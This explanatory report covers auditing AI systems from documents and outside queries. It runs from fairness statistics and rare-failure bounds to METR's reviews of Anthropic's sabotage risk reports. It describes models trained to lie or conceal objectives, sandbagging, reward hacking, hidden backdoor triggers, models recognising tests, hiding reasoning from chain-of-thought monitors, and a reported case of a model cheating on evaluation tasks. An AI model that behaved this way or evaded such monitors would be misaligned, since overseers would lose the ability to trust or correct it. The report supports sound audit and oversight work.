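# Auditing AI systems from published reports, without access to source code

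## What is an audit without source code?

An audit is a check of an organisation or product against criteria set beforehand. An AI auditor may examine a trained model, the product that contains it or the company that makes both, and the criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own promises. Often the auditor cannot read the source code, inspect the model's internals or see its training data, and so relies mostly on the developer's reports, test results and answers to questions, along with anything earlier auditors wrote. An audit based on the developer's written reports and answers, with no tests by the auditor, is a document review.

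Whether a document review counts as an audit depends on the definition. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented way of gathering objective evidence and judging from it how far the auditee (the organisation under audit) meets the criteria. Objective evidence means data that support the truth of something, whether from observation, measurement, testing or another source, so the definition does not require source code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for the most capable systems. It reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and a study of only a company's publications is an assessment in its terminology.

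This is partly a disagreement about what "audit" means, but people who hear that a system "passed an audit" tend to assume that the auditor examined its internals. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) warns that without a shared definition of the term, outsiders will struggle to verify a company's claim that its system passed an audit.

### First, second and third parties

Auditors also classify audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself or has someone check it on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone else with an interest in the organisation does the checking, as when a public agency tests a product for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an independent body does it, and ISO includes both certification firms and government regulators in this category.

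Writers on AI disagree about whether an auditor paid by the developer is a third party. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, apply "third-party" to ostensibly independent bodies engaged to make an assessment, such as Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. They add that such work may still not count as "external" oversight, because the company pays for it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reverse these terms. Under their definitions, an accounting firm that a developer pays to assess its hiring software is an external auditor, and only someone the company did not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist, is a third party. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the same firm is a second party because it has a contract with the developer.

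The broader sense of "third party" seems more useful. It covers any body independent of the developer and its customers, and who pays that body remains a separate and serious problem. But a reader who sees the phrase on a company's website cannot tell who hired the auditor.

### Levels of access

What an auditor can conclude depends heavily on what the auditor may see. From least to most contact with the model, the usual levels are these:

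1. Published documents only. The auditor reads what anyone can read: the developer's own publications, regulatory filings, research papers, press coverage, users' complaints.
2. Private documents and interviews. The developer opens internal test logs, incident reports, board minutes or records of computing use, and lets the auditor question staff.
3. Black-box queries. The auditor sends inputs to the system and observes its outputs, and gets nothing more.
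4. Partial internals, or grey-box access. The auditor also sees some intermediate information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.
5. White-box access. The auditor can inspect the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the values the model computes while handling an input), and can train the model further to see what emerges.

The order is a little misleading, because the levels do not nest. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) treat private documents, training data and internal findings as a separate kind of access, which they call "outside-the-box". By their account, even full white-box access does not let an auditor evaluate the developer's methods or data. An auditor who has the weights but none of the documents cannot tell, for instance, whether the developer ran a test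 five times and reported the best run. They also classify source code as outside-the-box access, not as part of white-box access.

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary system that went beyond black-box queries and limited documentation. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues still described black-box access as typical of third-party evaluations. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum an auditor should have, so a review of documents alone falls short of their standard. Experiments are needed to measure how much each further level of access improves an audit.

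### The chain from developer to reader

"Audited without source code" can describe two very different situations. In one, the auditor had only published material. In the other, the auditor saw much more, perhaps even the weights, but everyone else must rely on the published report. Brundage and colleagues recommend an arrangement of the second kind, in which the full report goes to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. New York City's Local Law 144 works similarly for hiring software. It requires an independent bias audit before first use and every year afterwards, and the public sees a summary.

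Readers can easily mistake an audit done with internal access for one based only on public documents, and vice versa. A thorough inspection may look superficial because its public summary lacks detail, and an "independent assessment" may be based only on a careful reading of the company's website. Unless the report states what access the auditor had, readers can't infer it from the report's length or tone.

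In both situations, information passes from the developer to the auditor, then into a report, and then to a reader, and every step requires someone's trust.

The developer trusts the auditor to keep its secrets and to judge fairly. The auditor trusts that the developer's documents are accurate, that the model in the test results is the one customers use, and that no important record is missing. Brundage and colleagues call this last point the "completeness problem" and treat it as the core difficulty of high-assurance audits, which aim to give readers a great deal of confidence. It is harder still for a document reviewer, who can investigate a conflict between two documents but usually has no sign that a document is missing.

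The developer often also influences the audit report. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on private information. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a hiring software company that controlled the publication of an audit by the consultancy ORCAA, after which conflicting accounts of the audit emerged.

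All of this also applies to the reader, who must further assume that the auditor was competent and independent, that the redactions hide trade secrets rather than bad news, and that the system has not changed since the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems.

Readers of an audit based on published reports don't need to trust the auditor much, since they can open the same documents and redo the work. But they have to trust the developer far more than they would in an audit with access to source code, because the auditor saw only what the developer chose to publish.

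### What source code leaves out

People who demand to see "the algorithm" usually picture a list of rules, and for much traditional software the picture is right. If a programmer wrote the eligibility rules of a benefits system into the code, then the code contains the rules. A system that learns from data is another matter. Suppose a hiring tool scores applicants by the formula

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

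where x₁ is years of experience and x₂ is months out of work, and it invites everyone whose score s is above zero. The source code contains this formula and little else. Training supplies the numbers w₁, w₂ and b. If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, time out of work makes no difference. If w₂ is −0.5, six months without a job wipe out three years of experience. The two tools treat people very differently and run identical code. A large language model is an extreme case of the same thing, with billions of such numbers.

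In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues examine what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model (its structure, without the learned numbers) and the trained model. Only the trained model determines how the system behaves, because the same data, procedure or structure can produce very different systems. Their example is Twitter, which published its "recommendation algorithm". Outsiders learned that half of a user's content came from accounts the user followed and half from elsewhere, but they could not work out from it how the system behaved. Code is therefore weak evidence, but Cen and colleagues think publishing it can still expose glaring flaws, or a gap between what a company claims and what it built.

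The law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair. It is the best-known general argument on the subject and covers automated decisions of all kinds, from visa lotteries to the selection of tax returns for inspection.

Source code is not sufficient for an audit, partly because reading code is an unreliable way to predict what it will do. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, remained in publicly available code for two years. Expert reviewers missed it, as did the best commercial tools for finding that class of error. Rice's theorem also shows that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, although people can still prove things about a particular program, especially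 if its designers planned for that. Kroll and colleagues add that with machine learning, the code exposes only the learning method and not the rule that the system derived from the data.

They point out that even a perfectly clear rule may not be the rule the organisation applied. For example, if a lottery program's code is public, an official who dislikes the winners can still rerun it until it picks the names they want, and every draw will be consistent with the code. Publishing a log of what the program did doesn't solve this, because people can rewrite logs.

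The claim that an audit does not need source code rests on cryptography. An agency can commit to a rule before it knows who will apply, using a digital record that hides the rule and prevents the agency from changing it later. The agency can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement while revealing nothing beyond its truth, to show that the rule produced a given decision without disclosing the rule. Kroll and colleagues call this property procedural regularity, which means that everyone faced the same rule and nobody designed it against a particular person.

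This half of the argument helps an outside auditor much less. Designers have to build such tools in from the start, as Kroll and colleagues stress, and an auditor cannot add them to a finished commercial product whose maker committed to nothing. A system can also be procedurally regular while consistently applying a bad rule. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) argues that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code, so constraints on the decision process cannot guarantee an absence of bias. Auditors therefore still have reason to examine the decisions themselves.

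### Why companies withhold it

Companies give several reasons for secrecy, and most have some force. Cen and Alur list intellectual property first, then security and privacy. Of the four components that Cen and colleagues compare, the training procedure is the most likely to reveal trade secrets, but even black-box access carries some risk, because a rival with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model. Training data may contain personal information that the law forbids a company to share. Some rules stop working once people know them. Kroll and colleagues point out that tax cheats would adjust their returns if they knew which signs the authorities look for. Some developers also withhold details of how their models might help someone build biological or chemical weapons, because those details could be misused.

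While lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, Google made the bolder claim that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is nearly right about code alone, given everything above, but it doesn't cover weights, training data or internal test results, which an auditor would most want. Most of the reasons for secrecy apply to publication but not to a confidential inspection. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive material, under carefully controlled terms, to financial auditors and to the security firms they pay to attack their systems.

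### What an auditor can find in public

An auditor without access to source code starts from a few types of published documents. Developers write the system cards and risk reports, and the other types come from audits done by someone else.

- System cards: a developer publishes one with a new model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards, often citing outside evaluators' findings.
- Risk reports: the developer argues in writing, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level.
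- Bias-audit summaries: the public part of the audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools.
- Platform audit reports: independent auditors' yearly findings on whether very large online platforms and search engines meet their obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act.
- Certificates: a certification body attests that a company's management system, meaning its policies and processes and not any one model, conforms to a standard.

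## What can an auditor establish without seeing inside?

An auditor with only black-box access to a system is much like a pollster, who sees a sample and has to infer the rest. How much the auditor can infer depends partly on the size of the sample, and statistical methods make it possible to calculate this effect fairly exactly.

### Measuring a fairness gap

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike. The simplest measure is the fairness gap, the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a given output, such as an invitation to interview. (Dividing one rate by the other, instead of subtracting, gives an impact ratio.) If the tool invites 50% of the men in the sample and 40% of the women, the gap is 10 percentage points. Another sample of applicants would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error (SE) measures how much the estimate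 typically varies from one sample to the next:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. With 100 cases per group,

SE = √( 0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100 ) = √0.0049 = 0.07

or 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly −4 to +24 points. The tool may treat the groups equally, or the true gap may be twice as large as it looks. With 2,000 cases per group, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points and the interval runs from 7 to 13. Now the auditor can be confident that there is a gap.

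Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. It also depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. A sample of 2,000 men and 50 women gives a standard error of 7 points, no better than 100 of each, and adding more men would hardly reduce it.

Samples shrink further when the auditor compares error rates, because each rate is calculated from only some of the cases. One comparison by race in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), of how often a model correctly flagged hospital stays that led to a readmission, uses 43 stays from 38 patients in one group and 31 stays from 24 patients in the other. In the experiments in *Access Denied* (2025), fairness estimates varied widely once the sample fell below 1,000 cases. When the researchers cut their samples by 70%, only 68% of the estimates still fell inside the interval from the full data. Some of the rest would be false alarms about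 systems that treat the groups equally.

A pass-or-fail threshold makes this worse. *Same Model, Different People* also re-ran audits of identical models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and checked whether the fairness gap stayed below 5 points. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the confidence interval contained the threshold, and in none of the 43 where it didn't. So an auditor whose interval contains the threshold should report the result as undecided. Even a clear result doesn't settle what to do about the gap. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) notes that most statistical methods for fairness audits only estimate the gap, and give no guidance on whether to fix the system, watch it or collect more data.

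### Failures that never appeared

Safety testers often have a different problem, which is that they find nothing. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time and the tests are independent. The chance of n clean tests in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This rule works well for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths.

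| Clean tests in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail 1,000 times in a million uses, or not at all. The test results are consistent with both.

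In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites for language models. Kaur calculated that a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used suite, 59% of the time. If the model fails on 1 in 100, its chance of passing every prompt drops below 5% once a suite has 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Existing tests are therefore decent evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

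For the worst harms, the number of tests required is impractical. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme against its developers. By the 3/n rule, that would take about three billion tests without a failure.

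Even these figures assume independent tests, and most test suites contain families of similar prompts. If one prompt in a family causes no trouble, the others probably won't either. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ the correlation within it. For 3,000 prompts in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the auditor has the equivalent of about 880 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 290. In an extreme example, outside reviewers of the DeepMind safety case concluded that 9 of its 11 tests of situational awareness (a model's grasp of what it is and its circumstances) tested essentially one ability, noticing that a task was impossible without changing a configuration file.

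The rule also covers only the mix of inputs that the auditor tested. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on data with hardly any snow and sold to someone who lives somewhere snowy. If snow appears in 1 of every 10,000 test inputs, the tester needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing any, yet the buyer may meet it on nearly every trip. Srivastava proves that when the tests are likely to include a trigger such as snow at most about once, no analysis of the outputs can reliably estimate the risk in use. An auditor who thinks of snow can test for it, so the theorem matters for triggers that nobody thought of or that somebody hid. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person with a secret key can plant a trigger that no feasible amount of testing will find.

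An auditor can't easily tell how well current tests match real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. This difference may not matter much, since the suites are meant to resemble attacks and most users aren't attackers. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

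Skilled testers can do better than these sample sizes suggest. Suppose a team of experts would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one only 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much, if the unsafe model failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one on half as many. The team's result can only be interpreted this way if both percentages are known. Estimating the first requires testing the team on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

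### The case against black-box audits in 2024

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access has limits beyond small samples. A language model accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they had already missed jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). Auditors also can't test the parts of a system separately, so if a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter that blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone later removes the filter.

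Casper and colleagues also thought that black-box results could mislead. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve this, because the reasons language models give tend not to match how they reached their answers.

With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures methodically using gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. The auditor can also train the model further. Researchers have shown that training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training, so a model that refuses to help may still have the knowledge to do so.

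An auditor can also study the model's internal representations directly. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. From outside, the auditor can only collect examples in which the model treats conservatives and liberals alike. Showing that the model's internal values contain no information about the user's politics would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't pander.

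Some of the evidence that Casper and colleagues present is less one-sided than their conclusion. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, came from researchers who developed them on open models and then tried them on the closed ones. A black-box auditor can do the same. Casper and colleagues also acknowledged that some black-box attacks were competitive against language models and that the tools for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect. They showed that white-box access permits techniques that black-box access rules out, but they did not measure how much better the resulting audits are.

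### How much access, data and compute?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three kinds of audit. They varied three things an auditor might have:

- Access: how much of the model the auditor sees. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the ones between input and output are called hidden layers. The lowest level of access was the final output. The next added the scores or probabilities behind it, and further levels added the hidden layers one at a time, working back from the output.
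- Data: how many queries the auditor can make.
- Compute: the size of the auditor's own analysis tool, a small neural network called a probe, which the researchers trained to do the auditor's job.

They needed models for which they already knew the right answer to score the probe. They trained probes 64 times for every combination of the three resources, with different random choices each time, and compared how well the probes did on unseen cases.

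To test how well a probe could estimate fairness gaps, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, each on its own artificial data, and rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training so that the gaps varied widely. The probe was given between 4 and 100 queries with the model's responses and estimated the gap. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, as long as the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. One would expect this from the standard error formula, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of outputs and the formula doesn't involve the model's internals.

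**Substituted answers.** The auditor has to detect a cheating developer, who sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen because it is similar to the real one but gets the opposite result. The researchers used another 1,500 small classifiers and scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

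When the probe saw only the model's predictions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute it had, because a bare "yes" or "no" does not reveal which input produced it. On average, adding the raw score behind the prediction raised AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The total of roughly 0.7 is far from reliable, though the best-resourced probes did better than the average. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped. Asking more questions through the same channel did not work here, but auditors have other ways to catch or prevent false answers, such as comparing them with a second source.

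The last task, on lies, used four real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a statement was true. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and answered correctly about the same statement when not told to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

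Access to hidden layers mattered more than the number of transcripts or the size of the probe, and nearly all the benefit came from the first layer provided, the one closest to the output. That layer added about 0.13 to AUROC on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe reached 0.90. With one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 on just 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

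Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Using only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could make up for not having access to the hidden layers. If regulators based a rule on access on one model, it could easily be wrong for another.

These high scores dropped when the researchers tested the probes on new kinds of lie. With full access and all the data, the probe averaged 0.99 on the kind it had trained on and 0.67 on the others. In one new setting, where the model gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, and giving them access to hidden layers made them worse. More training data also tended to lower performance slightly. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise when a model had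 been told to lie, rather than when it was lying. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably the more relevant score.

All of these audits were simulations. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and three small hidden layers, and the lies came from a benchmark. The researchers did not test access to weights, training data or internal documents, and did not let the auditor choose each query based on the last answer, as a good human tester would. Their charts of trade-offs show the best of 64 runs, which overstates what an auditor would typically achieve, although a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The exact figures probably won't carry over to commercial systems. The broad pattern, that the most valuable resource depends on the question, seems much more likely to carry over, because there is a simple reason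 for it in each task.

### Searching for a hidden objective

It is easier to detect a known kind of lie than to discover that a model has an undisclosed purpose. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective, a form of reward hacking (chasing a high score in training at the expense of what the developers want), and to conceal it. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to discover it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only query the model through an API (a software interface) did not.

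This is the most direct evidence that auditors with only outside access can miss something important, but it is one failure by one team. The successful team that Goyal and colleagues describe had training data as well as weights, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another exercise, in which testing from outside did not reliably distinguish models that concealed their abilities from harmless ones.

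Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test and got a different result. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had an AI investigator look for them. The investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. No tool that inspected the model's internals did as well overall.

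The result depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. On the hardest group, average success was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 points. The investigator also used its tools badly. In one case, a white-box tool identified features about competitive programming, which were directly related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that internals are useless, but it does suggest a qualification to Casper and colleagues' conclusion: access to internals helps auditors only as much as they can interpret them, and at present a well-designed set of outside queries may find more.

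### Which questions outside evidence can answer

An outside auditor can most easily establish that something is wrong. One harmful output that others can reproduce proves that the system is capable of it, however many other tests the system passes. Given enough cases of the right kind, an auditor can also measure anything that amounts to an average over outputs. This includes fairness gaps, error rates, how often a chatbot refuses reasonable requests, and whether a fairly common failure stays below a stated rate.

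Claims that something is absent are much harder to establish. No realistic number of queries can show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a hundred million uses. Outputs alone also can't show that a model lacks an ability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that a model that fails the tests of situational awareness may lack the ability, or may have it and choose not to use it. A model may also recognise a test and behave well only because of it, which is often hard to detect from outputs alone, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). An auditor usually also needs evidence beyond the outputs to establish why a tool rejected a particular applicant, or other questions of cause, and whether the answers came from the right model.

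Even an auditor with full access might not be able to answer these questions. The lie detectors had access to hidden layers throughout the network and still did poorly on unfamiliar lies. As of late 2026, nobody has a reliable method for answering some of these questions.

A document reviewer who has only the developer's test results can still calculate how well they support the developer's claims. If a developer claims that its model does not give dangerous advice and cites 500 test prompts with no failures, the reviewer can reply that this result is also consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 170. The calculation requires the developer to publish the counts, and many don't. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests.

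A published count can be exact and still not measure what an auditor needs to know. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that, on 4 of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the true share of such prompts between about 0.3% and 3.1%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. An auditor can therefore estimate how many prompts sometimes produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

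## How does an auditor assess a system from documents?

An auditor can use arithmetic to check how well one test result supports one claim. But a developer's risk report combines dozens of claims, most of them not about rates, into an argument about the overall risk. The auditor has to decide whether that argument is sound.

In industries such as nuclear power and railways, engineers call this kind of argument a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. AI developers' risk reports are similar, but in them developers usually argue that a risk is at some stated level, such as "very low", and treat whether that level is acceptable as a separate question.

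Some of the most detailed public reviews of such reports come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published reviews of three arguments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR also drew on its own tests of the same models and had access to far more information than the public did, so these reviews were not based purely on published documents.

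### The steps of a review

The auditor begins by listing the developer's claims and judging which matter most, since reports rarely mark them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies five claims that the argument depends on, none of which Anthropic had singled out.

The auditor next rebuilds the argument by working out which evidence supports which claim and which claims the conclusion depends on. One way to find the important evidence is to ask whether the conclusion would still hold if that evidence had come out the other way. Some arguments are easier to rebuild than others. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), Anthropic formalised its argument about misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in its August 2026 risk report, but was less formal about automated research and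 weapons.

Then the reviewer checks whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim, recent enough, and about the right version of the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, but one of its results on biological weapons comes from a trial of the older Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic did not repeat. People helped by the older model scored 2.53 times as well as a control group, below the danger threshold of 2.8. A result that close to the threshold gives little assurance that a stronger model would also fall below it. This mattered little here because Anthropic had already given the newer model its stricter safeguards.

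Comparing documents takes little effort and can reveal a surprising amount. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026) described alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, until Anthropic corrected the summary in June. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for another model, Anthropic amended the text to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. A careful reader could have caught the first problem, but probably only someone who knew what the testers had done could have caught the second.

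The auditor sends the developer written questions about anything the documents leave unclear. If the developer has redacted parts of its report, a reviewer needs the full text to say whether the redacted passages affect the conclusion, and can otherwise only note which claims depend on them.

Finally, the reviewer states a conclusion. It helps to judge whether the evidence supports a claim separately from whether the reviewer believes it. METR rates how adequate the information behind each major claim is, how rigorous the analysis is, and how much METR itself agrees with the claim. It also grades each objection by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, a significant issue casts real doubt on a claim without overturning the conclusion, and a critical issue leads METR to reject the conclusion. METR recorded no critical issues in any of the three reviews,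 although it came close to recording one in the last.

### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the company's first report of this kind, and served as practice for obligations it might later take on. It covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions, such as tampering with safety research, that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic made three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable on long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. The company then went through nine ways sabotage might happen and argued that each added little risk.

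METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model was below one of the company's own danger thresholds. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, which had tested an early version of the model.

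Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of the assumptions its assessment would rest on and asked whether the company could confirm each one. The assumptions included that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability and that Anthropic had held back nothing researchers would consider essential. This partly addresses the completeness problem, because a developer that has hidden something must then lie about it in writing rather than just keep quiet.

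METR also tried to check the answers, which it could not publish. It asked Anthropic to let staff read them, and arranged to interview employees who hadn't yet read them. By publication it had interviewed only one volunteer. That interview turned up no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is a weak check on a whole company.

The most useful result came from a follow-up question. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or other models can check it for signs of bad intent. If training rewards or penalises this reasoning, the model may learn to make it look innocent regardless of what it then does. Anthropic first indicated that there had been negligible training pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of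 its report. Outside readers could not have found this in the published text, and it seems that the report's own authors hadn't noticed it either.

METR asked for more detail on four other matters:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors;
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early snapshots of the model;
- how Anthropic had calculated the growth in training compute from one model to the next;
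- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

Anthropic answered all of them and said it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. METR could not verify the compute estimates.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but three significant issues remained. Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning covered complex tasks, but hiding a goal might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down. Similarly, METR thought the model might recognise tests without mentioning it, which would weaken the evidence from its good behaviour in them. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of the actions required for some kinds of sabotage.

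METR's smaller objections were often about relevance. Anthropic had cited the model's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complicated plans, but METR thought the two were barely related. An outsider with only the public report could have made that objection.

An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. The number fell because Anthropic had changed its report or answered METR's points. METR also compared the redacted and unredacted texts. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned training compute and the differences between Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. The published report omits this information but, at METR's suggestion, discloses that Anthropic shared it with METR.

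### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had rearranged its argument into four general claims and eight pathways by March 2026, when METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. METR saw a draft of the internal review and the full report, including its five redacted passages, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had more doubts about the steps. It was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The tests relied on artificial scenarios, which the model might recognise as artificial. Anthropic's assessment had also missed some examples of misbehaviour. METR had found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, against 5 for the previous model, though the comparison is rough because METR's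 infrastructure and detection methods differed between the two.

Rebuilding the argument helps an auditor notice when several claims rely on the same evidence. Anthropic's case on three of the eight pathways relied on the same alignment tests, so METR only "mostly" agreed with those three. An auditor who assessed each pathway separately might have thought all three were well defended.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic gave very limited evidence of what the model could not do. METR also compared the report with the earlier pilot and noticed an omission that anyone who read both could have spotted. The pilot's conclusion depended partly on the assumption that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale with possibly weaker safeguards. The new report no longer listed this assumption, although one pathway still needed it.

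Anthropic's private answers reduced some of METR's concerns and increased another. The company disclosed methodological problems in an experiment that tested whether the model could complete hidden side tasks unnoticed, and said the true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan of training environments, meant to find any that might reward power-seeking, had failed on 4% of the environments, but that people had done a basic check of those. After learning this and other details about the scan, METR reduced its objection from significant to minor.

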